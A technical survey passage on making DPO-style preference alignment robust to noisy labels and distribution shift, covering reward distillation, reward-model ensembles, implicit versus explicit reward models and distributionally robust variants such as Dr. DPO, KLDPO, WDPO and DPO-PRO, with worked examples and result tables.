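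Their theory gives some support for waiting before correcting anything. When labels are reversed at random, reducing a pair's weight early in training removes more good signal than noise. It starts to help only once DPO's average weight on correctly labelled pairs falls below the flip rate. For a flip rate of 30%, that means margins of about 0.85. CompassDPO waits until 30% of training is done before mixing in reversed labels, and PLC-DPO also begins with plain DPO, whereas PORT applies its weights from the first step. Waiting too long is also risky, because the policy may have memorised the wrong labels by then.

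Budgets limit the damage a method's mistakes can do. CompassDPO's average $w$ in a batch cannot exceed 0.3, and performance declined when Liu, Yang and colleagues set the budget much higher. A soft cap leaves hard pairs some influence. Too strong a cap also hurt performance, which they attribute to losing useful gradients from those pairs. In PLC-DPO, removing the warm-up and the confidence check lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 48.9%, below plain DPO. Cho and colleagues took that average over the four benchmarks with the clearest trends, so it may overstate the effect, but it is the best direct evidence that these precautions matter.

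These safeguards help less with rare subjects. If only one pair in a thousand covers a subject, the policy may still rank that subject's pairs no better than chance when the warm-up ends. The main results are averages over test prompts, so they would barely change if the policy failed on a subject that makes up 1% of those prompts. Some methods for handling distribution shift instead give high-loss pairs more weight, to protect such groups.

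Some researchers argue that hard pairs are best left out even when their labels are right. The main example is *Principled Data Selection for Alignment: The Hidden Risks of Difficult Examples* (2025). As Cao and colleagues describe it, the method filters out examples that are too difficult for the model's capacity, whether or not they are correctly labelled. That would explain why RAPPO can help without finding wrong labels. However, *LIONs* (2024) found that training on 100,000 pairs beat every filtering method it tested on a set a tenth of that size. Those filters used properties such as answer length and score differences, not the policy's loss, but the result suggests that discarding pairs hurts performance.

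Evidence from outside the policy can better distinguish wrong labels from the policy's own mistakes. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability from several people's labels for the same pairs, and leaves out pairs whose labels remain inconsistent. If five reliable annotators agree on a preference to which the policy assigns a low probability, the policy is probably wrong. This method needs several labels for each pair, whereas DPO needs only one.

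## May 2024: distilling reward-model scores computed in advance

In May 2024, Fisch and colleagues proposed replacing the labels with another kind of evidence from outside the policy, the scores of a separately trained reward model. They train the reward model on the preference data, score every answer in a fixed data set once, and fit the policy's implicit rewards to those scores by minimizing the squared error. This is a form of *distillation*, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher).

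### Fitting score differences

The derivation of DPO implies that the optimal policy's margin on any pair equals the difference between the two rewards. Distillation trains the policy towards this equality directly. With $r$ for the reward model's score and $m$ for the margin between $y_1$ and $y_2$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-m\big)^2\Big]$$

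Suppose the reward model gives two answers scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, which under the Bradley-Terry model means a 69% chance that a person prefers the first. With a beta of 0.1, the loss is zero when the log-ratio gap is 0.8/0.1 = 8. The loss is 0.64 at the start of training, 0.09 at a gap of 5 and 0.49 at a gap of 15, so training reduces the gap if it goes above 8.

Distillation doesn't use the label directly. If an annotator mistakenly chose the second answer, DPO would keep pushing the gap below zero, while the distillation target would still be +8. The mistake can affect distillation only through the reward model, which also learns from all the other pairs.

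Every target is finite because every score is finite, but a target can still be extreme. An overfitted reward model might score two answers 10 points apart. With a beta of 0.1, that gives a target of 100, which is practically the same as DPO's infinite target. The protection therefore depends on the reward model fitting its labels less tightly than a DPO policy would, as Azar and colleagues suggested reward models do.

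Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, report a test that supports this. They trained both kinds of reward on randomly flipped labels, with the same starting network and optimisation settings. The implicit reward memorised the labels completely, while the explicit reward model stayed at chance. This does not always hold, since the reward model in the earlier handwritten-digit test did badly after long training on noisy labels.

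### Theorem 1 and its coverage condition

Theorem 1 states that minimising the distillation loss gives exactly the policy that RLHF would reach with the same reward function, for any beta above zero. The proof uses the fact that the RLHF-optimal policy has zero loss on every pair, so any other minimiser must also have zero loss on every pair in the data. It therefore gives the two answers in each pair the same probability ratio as the RLHF-optimal policy does. If the ratios match for all answers, the two policies are identical, because probabilities sum to 1.

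The theorem therefore requires the training data to include every possible pair of answers to every prompt. A slightly weaker condition would be enough for the proof, since a chain of pairs linking all the answers to a prompt would also determine the ratios. No data set of long texts comes close to meeting either condition.

Suppose three answers are equally likely under the reference model, and the data contain only the pair with scores of 1.2 and 0.4. A gap of 8 in log-probability means that the first answer is $e^8$, or about 2,980, times as likely as the second. A policy that gives the three answers probabilities of 99.97%, 0.03% and 0% has zero loss, and so does one that gives them 1%, 0.0003% and 99%. Fisch and colleagues show that distillation gives the rejected answer a finite target relative to the preferred one. The loss still doesn't stop both answers from losing probability to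 a third.

Distillation makes coverage easier to improve. The loss needs scores but no labels, so developers can add as many unlabelled pairs as they have the compute to score. They can also use a reward model much larger than the policy, because it isn't needed after the scores are computed. The main experiments used neither option. The policy and reward model started from the same network and were trained on the same pairs.

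### IPO as a special case

IPO amounts to distillation with scores that indicate only which answer was preferred. If the preferred answer always scores 1 and the rejected answer always scores 0, every pair has a target margin of 1, and the distillation loss becomes $(1-\beta h)^2$, where $h$ is the log-ratio gap. Apart from a constant factor, this is IPO's squared loss with a target gap of $1/\beta$, which is twice the original target of $1/(2\tau)$ when $\tau=\beta$.

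The table compares the target gaps for three pairs. It assumes one label per pair and sets beta and $\tau$ to 0.1.

| Score difference | Implied preference | DPO | IPO | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | infinite | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 69% | infinite | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 95% | infinite | 5 | 30 |

Distillation also avoids the conflict between IPO's targets that arises when the data include an implied comparison. If three answers score 0, 0.5 and 1.2, the target margins are 0.5 and 0.7 for the neighbouring pairs and 1.2 for the outer pair. The first two add up to the third, so adding the outer pair leaves the solution unchanged. IPO is a special case of the distillation loss, but Theorem 1 doesn't cover it, because the theorem assumes one fixed score per answer, and under IPO an answer that wins one comparison and loses another would need a score of both 1 and 0.

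### Optimising for the worst reward model in a set

A policy distilled from a bad reward model will be bad too. Fisch and colleagues therefore replace the single reward model with a set $\mathcal{S}$ of plausible ones, and look for the policy that does best under the least favourable member:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r\in\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

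Subtracting the reference model's average reward matters because reward models can have different zero points. Without this step, the "worst" model might be the one that gives low scores to everything. A small set of reward models may contain no good approximation to human preferences, but with a very large set, almost any change will be scored poorly by at least one model, which leaves the policy close to the reference model.

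Theorem 2 reduces this to finding the optimal policy for each reward model separately, then picking the one closest to the reference model in forward KL divergence. Suppose the reference model gives two answers 50% of the time each, beta is 0.5, and two reward models score the first answer higher than the second by 0.8 and 0.2. Their optimal policies give the first answer 83% and 60% of the time. The forward KL divergences are 0.29 and 0.02, so the theorem's solution is the 60% policy. This policy also solves the worst-case problem, since a policy's improvement is always smaller under the second reward model.

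The theorem can fail when the reward models disagree about which answer is better, as the earlier 50/50 example showed. It can fail for a set of a few separately trained networks because the set does not contain their weighted averages.

For training, the constraint becomes a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pdistill}}=\min_{r\in\mathcal{S}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}(r,\pi_\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]$$

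Taking the minimum makes the policy follow whichever reward model it already matches best on each batch. All margins are zero at the start, so the rule is cautious in the sense that it first picks the reward model with the smallest squared score differences on the batch. But the policy can follow different reward models on different batches, so it may not end up optimal for any of them.

The forward KL term is the same as in pessimistic DPO, and it has an effect even with a single reward model. In that case, its implicit set contains all reward functions whose score differences are close enough to those of the trained model. In the example with a target margin of 0.8, suppose the two answers are used in place of samples from the reference model. With a beta of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.01, the margin then stops at 0.75, which is $\gamma/(2\beta)=0.05$ short of the target and corresponds to a gap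 of 7.5.

More usefully, the forward KL term selects among policies with the same squared error. In the example with three answers, every policy with a gap of 8 fits the score difference. Of these, the policy with the lowest forward KL gives the answers probabilities of 67%, 0.02% and 33%, so the unjudged answer keeps the one-third it had under the reference model.

### The length-bias test

The main experiment used TL;DR summarisation and simulated a data set in which length is misleading. Fisch and colleagues first trained an "oracle" reward model on the human preferences, then relabelled all the pairs with it so that they could treat its scores as the truth for both labelling and evaluation. After relabelling, the longer summary (by at least 10% in tokens) won 61% of the time.

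They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time, in steps of 10 percentage points. All the labels agreed with the oracle and only the selection of pairs was unrepresentative, so the experiment tests distribution shift, not wrong labels. The sets with low percentages are the difficult ones, because shorter summaries usually win in them even though the oracle tends to favour longer ones.

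All policies and reward models started from PaLM 2 XS, a small Google language model, and the policies first went through SFT on human-written summaries. Each policy then trained for 10,000 steps of 16 pairs. DPO and IPO competed with four methods:

- distilled DPO, with one reward model trained on the same 30,000 pairs
- pessimistic DPO, which has the forward KL penalty but no reward model
- pessimistic distilled DPO, which combines the two
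- an ensemble method, which uses the pessimistic loss with five reward models.

For the ensemble, they trained five reward models, each on a different subset of the biased training set. The longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time in the five subsets, respectively. The ensemble used no extra labels, but each model had less training data. For example, if the longer summary wins only 20% of the 30,000 training pairs, the subset in which it wins 80% can contain at most 7,500 pairs.

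Every method improved considerably on the SFT model at every level of bias. When the longer summary won at most 50% of the time, all three distillation methods got significantly higher oracle scores than DPO and IPO, and the ensemble was generally the best of the three. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model scored highest, again significantly above DPO and IPO. Pessimistic DPO had no advantage over the distillation methods, which suggests that the gain comes from the reward model's scores.

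The error bars account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. Pilot runs suggested that the random seed mattered little, and a fuller check was too expensive.

### Why the ensemble worked

To find out how the ensemble helped, Fisch and colleagues recorded which reward model best matched the policy on each training example. On data that favoured short summaries, the best match was often a reward model trained on a subset that favoured long ones, and vice versa. They conclude that the ensemble lets a policy learn from reward models that don't share the bias of its training data.

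The minimum in the loss may explain this pattern. When the shorter summary in a pair is better, quality and length have opposite effects on the scores from a reward model that favours length, so the score difference is small and easy for the policy to match. If so, the method tends to counteract any bias in the data, harmful or not. That would fit the results, since the ensemble did best where the data's bias conflicted with the oracle's preferences and lost its lead where the two agreed.

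The experiment also favors the ensemble, because its designers knew that length was the problem and built the five subsets around it. When they instead used checkpoints from one reward model's training run, which had all learned from the same biased data, they saw no gain.

Earlier work on RLHF found a similar limit. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) summarises a study by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles reduced but did not eliminate the exploitation of reward-model flaws, because the members often shared systematic errors. An ensemble can help when researchers know about a bias and can vary it between subsets, but there is little evidence here that it helps with biases nobody has noticed.

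The advantage of distilling from a single reward model over DPO is harder to explain as robustness to length bias, since the reward model was trained on the same skewed pairs as DPO. The advantage probably comes from softer, finite targets, which would help on any data set. But the gain was small on Anthropic's Helpfulness data, where the experiment added no bias. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, win rates against the SFT model were 65.8% for the ensemble method, 65.6% for distillation from one reward model and 64.2% for DPO.

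The ensemble won 49.7% of direct comparisons against DPO and lost 46.9%. Distillation from one reward model won 48.2% and lost 48.2%. The paper calls the improvements on unbiased data "modest but consistent", which is hard to reconcile with the single-model tie.

### The cost of bringing back a reward model

Distillation fails the third of the five conditions for a simple method because it brings back a reward model, or five for the ensemble. It still uses a fixed data set and generates no responses during policy training. Policy training still minimises one loss by gradient descent, although training the reward model adds an earlier supervised stage.

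Scoring is much faster than generating text because the reward model can process a whole answer at once. The scores also remain valid when a developer changes beta or trains another policy.

Fisch and colleagues trained policies on 32 TPU v3 chips and reward models on 16, both at about 0.1 steps per second, so 10,000 steps of policy training take about 890 chip-hours and 3,000 steps of reward-model training take about 130. Excluding scoring, one reward model adds about 15% to the compute needed to train a policy, and five add about 75%. The increase depends heavily on the set-up. In the experiments of Zhang, Zhou and Cai, which used a reward model as large as the policy, distilled DPO took 1.54 hours, 67% longer than the 0.92 hours for DPO.

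Distillation adds gamma and everything involved in training the reward model as new settings, so it makes the fifth condition harder to meet too. For an ensemble, the most important decision is how its members should differ, and that can't be handled by setting a default value.

### Distilling probabilities instead of scores

Squared error treats a change in score difference from 10 to 12 as seriously as one from 0 to 2. In terms of preferences, the first is a change from 99.995% to 99.999% and the second from 50% to 88%. Zhang, Zhou and Cai therefore distil the preference probability. Their method, DP3O, converts the score difference into a probability $\hat p$ that $y_w$ is better and mixes it with the original label:

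$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DP3O}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[q\log\sigma(m)+(1-q)\log\sigma(-m)\big],\qquad q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

This is conservative DPO with a separate flip rate for each pair, $1-q$. With $\alpha=0$, the minimum for the example pair is still at a margin of 0.8. With $\alpha=0.5$, the label moves $q$ towards 1, from 0.69 to 0.845, which raises the target gap from 8 to 17. With $\alpha=1$, the method is plain DPO. A pair's weight in the gradient is $q-\sigma(m)$, which never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so one extreme score cannot dominate a batch as it can with squared error.

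*Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects to matching a teacher's margins on fixed data because the teacher's reward can conflict with the labels. Mixing in the label answers this objection, but whether to do so depends on whether the label or the teacher's reward is wrong more often.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai compared these methods on single-turn conversations from Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, with 4,700 training prompts. They used a reward model based on Mistral-7B to provide the labels and evaluate the results, and started the policies from Pythia-2.8B. The table gives the average of two win rates, one against the SFT model and one against the preferred answers in the data. Iterative DPO repeatedly generates new answers and labels them with the trained reward model.

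| Average win rate (%) by share of labels reversed | 0% | 30% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| rDPO | 58.3 | 55.0 | 37.1 |
| Distilled DPO | 64.6 | 55.3 | 37.8 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

With no labels reversed, distilled DPO beat DPO by only 1.3 points, much as on the Helpfulness data. With 30% reversed, it led by 6.1 points without being given the flip rate. At 45% its lead disappeared, presumably because a reward model trained on such labels predicts the true preferences little better than the policy does. Iterative DPO was hurt most at that level. It turns the reward model's scores into new hard labels, whereas distillation can preserve the reward model's uncertainty in the policy.

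The results on larger models are mixed. After training on UltraFeedback, distilled DPO had a higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than DPO with Mistral-7B (16.6% against 15.1%), but a lower one with Llama-3-8B (17.3% against 18.2%). DP3O scored highest on both models, at 17.6% and 19.3%, and IPO scored lowest. The DPO and IPO figures came from another paper, so small differences mean little.

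### Explicit and implicit reward models

One argument for distillation is that a separate reward model judges new answers better than a DPO policy's implicit reward does. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They fine-tuned three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on one of three preference data sets, once as an explicit reward model and once with DPO, and measured how often each version correctly ranked the two answers in new pairs.

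The explicit reward model and the implicit reward did equally well on new pairs from the training data set, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On data sets from other sources, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of the experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. The implicit reward also did worse when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, or when only the model that wrote the answers changed.

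Yet the original DPO policy had beaten the PPO policy on the same shift from Reddit to news. How accurately a model ranks given answers is different from how well it writes.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* The two kinds of reward model can share the same network, data and loss. The explicit one computes its score from the network's hidden representation of the whole answer, while the implicit one adds up log-ratios for the answer's individual tokens. Raising the implicit reward of one answer may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged, or even lower it, because the paraphrase uses different tokens. An explicit model gives similar scores to answers with similar representations, whatever their wording.

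Their experiments with six models trained on UltraFeedback mostly support this. Explicit reward models did better on new pairs from the same data and on paraphrased or translated pairs. But when the subject changed to mathematics or code, implicit rewards did as well or better. So the advantage that Lin and colleagues found for explicit reward models depends on how the new data differ from the training data.

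The same paper rules out a popular alternative explanation, that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must be able to write good answers as well as recognise them. The researchers trained implicit and explicit reward models to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model picked the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs and the explicit one in 98.0%, even though the implicit model could not produce a single correct route.

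This is possible because, by a theorem, a policy can score correct answers higher than wrong ones by a margin $\delta$ without raising the total probability of the correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, so an answer that started with probability $10^{-20}$ would still be practically impossible.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai also found that explicit reward models were better than implicit ones at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 generated answers, and that the explicit models' probabilities were closer to the true ones. The comparison of probabilities may be unfair, because the formula they print for the implicit probability leaves out beta, which would make the probabilities far too extreme. In a more relevant test, they replaced DP3O's teacher with an implicit reward model, and the resulting policy was worse.

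None of this shows that a distilled policy generalises as well as its teacher. The policy learns the teacher's scores only for the answers in the training set, and it remains an implicit reward model, with the same dependence on particular tokens. Even if the teacher would score a good paraphrase highly, the policy can learn this only if the training set contains paraphrases. The option to add unlabelled pairs may therefore be distillation's most valuable feature, but the main experiments did not use it.

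### Other uses of the same scores

Several groups independently developed reward distillation. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) places their methods in one family according to where the answers come from and which loss compares the rewards.

A few months before Fisch and colleagues, Mao and colleagues published a version for fixed data in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (2024). Their value-based calibration divides each score difference by the standard deviation of the scores of sampled answers to the same prompt. A difference of 0.8 becomes 2 if the standard deviation is 0.4, and 0.4 if it is 2. This puts prompts on a common scale, which helps if a reward model's scores vary more on some subjects than on others. It also enlarges trivial differences when all the answers are about equally good. REBEL, by Gao and colleagues, applies the squared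 loss to answers that the policy generates during training, so it fails the second condition for simplicity as well as the third.

Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, extend the idea to any number of candidate answers per prompt. If the policy currently gives candidate $i$ a share $p_i$ of the probability among the candidates, its target share is

$$q_i\propto p_i\,e^{\eta r_i/\tau}$$

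where $\eta$ is a step size and $\tau$ a temperature. Training then reduces the cross-entropy between target and policy. For two equally likely candidates with scores of 1.2 and 0.4 and $\eta/\tau=1$, the first one's target is 69%.

Unlike the targets of Fisch and colleagues, this target changes as the policy does. Once the policy reaches 69%, the same scores produce a target of 83%, and after ten complete updates the odds would be about 2,980 to 1. The formula penalises distance from the current policy but not from a frozen reference model, so nothing in it stops the target from rising. Repeated passes over the data could therefore bring back the unlimited confidence that distillation was supposed to prevent.

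The evidence for DDO-RM is also limited. With the small model Pythia-410M, it ranked 56.0% of UltraFeedback test pairs correctly, against 52.4% for DPO, averaged over three random seeds. The test did not examine generated text, and DDO-RM learned from a reward model's scores, which DPO lacked. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that the result is preliminary and that PPO with the same reward model would be a fairer comparison. According to the recent theory they use to motivate the method, learning a reward model first requires less data when the reward is simpler than the policy it implies. The same theory favours direct methods such as DPO when the reward model cannot represent people's preferences accurately.

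## July 2024 onwards: training against the worst plausible data

An ensemble of reward models protects a policy against one bad reward model. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) applies similar worst-case reasoning to the training data. It minimises the loss on the worst data distribution within some distance of the observed one. Several versions of DPO use this idea or its mathematics. Most of them give more weight to pairs with a high loss, but Dr. DPO gives those pairs less weight.

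### The set of distributions and its radius

Let $P$ be the distribution of labelled pairs in the data and $D$ a measure of the distance between distributions. DRO solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(m)\big]$$

where $\ell(m)$ is the DPO loss at margin $m$ and $\rho$ is the *radius* of the set. A radius of zero gives plain DPO.

Total variation, the simplest distance to picture, is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the data contain two equally common pairs with losses of 0.3 and 2.0, so the average loss is 1.15. With a radius of 0.1, the worst case moves a tenth of the total weight from the low-loss pair to the high-loss one, making the weights 40% and 60% and raising the loss to 1.32. With a radius of 0.5, all the weight is on the high-loss pair, and the policy learns nothing from the other.

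A large radius also makes the policy favor the preferred response less strongly. In the earlier example where 80% of people prefer A to B, the right margin is 1.39. A radius of 0.1 allows for a true share as low as 70%, which lowers the target margin to 0.85. A radius of 0.3 allows for an even split, which lowers the target to zero. If people's preferences have not changed, training to that target discards a real preference without any benefit.

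Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic used total variation for both DPO and RLHF with a separate reward model in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025). If the worst-case distribution can differ from the data only in how it weights the existing pairs, it moves a share $\rho$ of the weight from the pairs with the lowest loss to those with the highest.

### Dr. DPO and the most favourable data

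Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced Dr. DPO, short for "distributionally robustifying DPO". Its loss replaces the ordinary average with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Dr}}=-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(-\frac{\ell(m)}{\beta'}\Big)\Big]$$

Each pair's share of the weight is proportional to $\exp(-\ell/\beta')$, so it shrinks as the loss grows. A very large $\beta'$ gives plain DPO. With the default value of 1, the pairs with losses of 0.3 and 2.0 get 85% and 15% of the weight. In the earlier batch of eight, the pair with the reversed label supplies 12.5% of the gradient under Dr. DPO, the same as each of the others, compared with 74% under DPO.

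Wu and colleagues' objective maximises the likelihood of the labels over both the policy and the data distribution, so it picks the most favourable distribution in the set, although they describe it as optimising against "worst-case pairwise scenarios". Their Theorem 4.2 has the same problem. It states that, with enough data, the Dr. DPO loss is an upper bound on the loss under a distribution within the radius. This can fail for the original data set, which is always within the radius. In the two-pair example, its average loss is 1.15, but the Dr. DPO loss is only 0.83. The bound does hold for the reweighted data that Dr. DPO selects.

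The optimistic choice still makes sense when labels are wrong, for the same reason as capping or dropping high-loss pairs.

With the default $\beta'$ of 1, Dr. DPO's loss is $-\log\mathbb{E}[\sigma(m)]$, because $\exp(-\ell(m))=\sigma(m)$. Over a whole data set, the policy that minimises this loss also minimises the average of $\sigma(-m)$, which is SymPO's sigmoid loss. Dr. DPO can therefore tolerate random flips even when the flip rate is unknown, but it also shares SymPO's tendency towards extreme margins.

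The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's helpful-harmless conversations. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the same order as the labels. The win rate is how often GPT-4 judged the model's answer better than the preferred answer in the data.

| | Accuracy (%), none reversed | Accuracy (%), 40% reversed | Win rate (%), none reversed | Win rate (%), 40% reversed |
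|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| Conservative DPO | 63.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO led in every column without moving further from the reference model than DPO did. With 40% of labels reversed, its KL divergence was 7.96, against 8.32 for DPO. Its accuracy was lower at that level than with no labels reversed, but its win rate was five points higher. Reversing labels should not improve a model's answers, so differences of a few points in these win rates are not reliable.

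Wu and colleagues also use DRO to reinterpret DPO's beta. They treat the limit on the policy's distance from the reference model as a radius, and conclude that a worse reference model needs a smaller beta. In their film-review test, a beta of 0.01 worked better than 0.1 after SFT on only low-quality text. This result is plausible even without DRO, since there is good reason to move the policy away from a bad starting point. A lower beta did not repair the damage from reversed labels.

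### KLDPO and the opposite weighting

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, had a different problem in mind. Preferences vary between regions and social groups and change over time, so the people who use a model may want different things from the people who labelled its data. Their method KLDPO measures distance with the KL divergence and approximates the worst case by giving pair $i$ a share of the weight

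$$q_i\propto\exp\Big(\frac{\ell_i}{\tau}\Big)$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. Each training step computes the losses, turns them into weights and minimises the weighted loss. A lower temperature corresponds to a larger radius.

The formula differs from Dr. DPO's only in the sign in the exponent. The table compares the two methods at a temperature of 1 (for Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$). The last column uses the earlier case where 80% of people prefer A and labels are plentiful.

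| | Weights for losses of 0.3 and 2.0 | Weighted loss | Reversed pair's share of the gradient in the batch of eight | Target margin at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 0.85 and 0.15 | 0.56 | 12.5% | infinite |
| DPO | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.15 | 74% | 1.39 |
| KLDPO | 0.15 and 0.85 | 1.74 | 98% | 0.69 |

Dr. DPO largely ignores the pair with a loss of 2.0, while KLDPO trains mostly on it. If the pair's label is wrong, KLDPO is learning mostly from a mistake. If the label is right and the pair comes from a small group of users whose preferences the policy has not learned, Dr. DPO is neglecting that group. As with capping single pairs, a developer cannot tell these cases apart from the loss alone. Because both methods are called "robust", it is easy to miss that the developer has to decide in advance whether wrong labels or neglected groups are the greater danger.

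The last column also shows a difference in confidence. KLDPO multiplies DPO's target margin by $\tau/(1+\tau)$, so it halves the target at a temperature of 1. Xu and colleagues used much lower temperatures, between 0.005 and 0.1. At 0.005, a loss 0.01 higher multiplies a pair's weight by 7.4, so training on a batch comes close to training on its highest-loss pair. The target margin for an 80% preference at that temperature would be 0.007 if each pair had many labels, but with one label per pair the margin can still grow without limit, as in DPO.

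### WDPO and small changes to the text

KLDPO can only reweight pairs that are in the data. WDPO, from the same paper, uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move as well as how much. The set then includes pairs that are slightly different from the observed ones. Searching all such changes is not feasible, so Xu and colleagues approximate the worst case with a penalty:

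$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WDPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\rho\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_z\,\ell\rVert^2\big]}$$

Here $z$ is the input, and the gradient measures how much the loss would change if the input changed slightly. The penalty therefore favours policies whose ranking does not depend on small details. Words are discrete, so in practice the gradient has to be taken with respect to the vectors that represent them. Minimising the penalty also means differentiating a gradient, which takes a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues tested only KLDPO on their largest model because of the compute required.

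They prove that the parameter error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$ for both methods, where $n$ is the number of pairs, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. Halving the error bound therefore requires 16 times as much data for the robust methods and 4 times as much for DPO. The proof assumes log-linear policies and data that cover every direction of the feature space. They think the slower rate may be a limit of the proof technique and leave proving a better rate as an open problem.

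In their most direct test of shift, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then gradually changed the evaluation to reward anger. As expected from DRO, WDPO and KLDPO did worse than DPO when the evaluation matched the training, but they stayed stable as the preference moved towards anger, while DPO's performance fell sharply below theirs.

Their tests on larger models are harder to interpret. They trained Llama models on answers that a reward model had ranked, then ran standard benchmarks. With 8 billion parameters and a temperature of 0.01, KLDPO scored higher than DPO on instruction following (0.75 against 0.62) and mathematics (0.22 against 0.03), but lower on multistep reasoning (0.36 against 0.44). DPO's mathematics score is suspiciously low, since the 3-billion-parameter DPO model scored 0.08. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, trained the same 8-billion-parameter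 model with plain DPO on different preference data and report 0.75 for instruction following and 0.20 for mathematics, on what appear to be the same tests. Much of KLDPO's gain could therefore come from a weak DPO baseline.

### Group Robust Preference Optimization

If developers know which group each pair comes from, they can protect groups without chasing single pairs. Ramesh and colleagues (2024) did this in Group Robust Preference Optimization, which adapts an older method called group DRO. It gives each group $g$ a weight $\omega_g$ and solves

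$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\omega}\;\sum_g\omega_g\,\mathcal{L}_g(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the average DPO loss in the group and the weights sum to 1. Training alternates between two updates. It multiplies each weight by $\exp(\eta\mathcal{L}_g)$, with a small step size $\eta$, and rescales the weights. It then updates the policy on the weighted loss.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.3 and 0.9 and start with equal weights, and the step size is 0.1. The second group's weight is 51.5% after one step and would be 65% after ten if the losses did not change. In practice, its loss falls as its weight rises, and the weights stop changing when the losses are equal.

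Averaging over a group makes the method less sensitive to scattered mistakes than KLDPO. If 10% of the labels in every group are wrong, the losses rise in all of them and the weights hardly change. The method can still put too much weight on a group whose members disagree. When opinion is evenly split, no policy can get the average loss below 0.69, whereas a group with 80% agreement can reach 0.50. The divided group would therefore keep gaining weight long after the policy had learned all it could from it.

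The main obstacle is that most preference data sets do not record who the users or labellers were.

### DPO-PRO changes only the preference probability

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that the sets of plausible data in Dr. DPO, KLDPO and WDPO are too broad. Developers choose the prompts and generate the answers, so they know this text well. A set that also covers changes in prompts and answers can cause the policy to be optimized for text that rarely occurs. Their method, DPO-PRO, keeps the text fixed and varies only the preference.

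It needs an estimate $q$ of the probability that $y_1$ is better than $y_2$, and lets the true probability $p$ differ from it as long as

$$(p-q)^2\le\rho\,q(1-q)$$

The loss of a pair is $p\,\ell(m)+(1-p)\,\ell(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$. This is a straight line in $p$, so the worst value is always at one end of the allowed range:

$$\hat p=\begin{cases}\max\big(0,\;q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\big)&\text{if } m>0\\[2pt]\min\big(1,\;q+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\big)&\text{if } m\le 0\end{cases}$$

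The worst case lowers the support for $y_1$ if the policy favours $y_1$, and raises it if the policy favours $y_2$. With $q=0.7$ and $\rho=0.1$, that support can range from 0.555 to 0.845. The training code computes $\hat p$, puts it into the loss and takes an ordinary gradient step. Unlike KLDPO and WDPO, the method solves its worst-case problem exactly.

The margins at which the loss is smallest show how it treats weak preferences.

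| Estimated preference $q$ | Target margin without DRO | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.42 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.14 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

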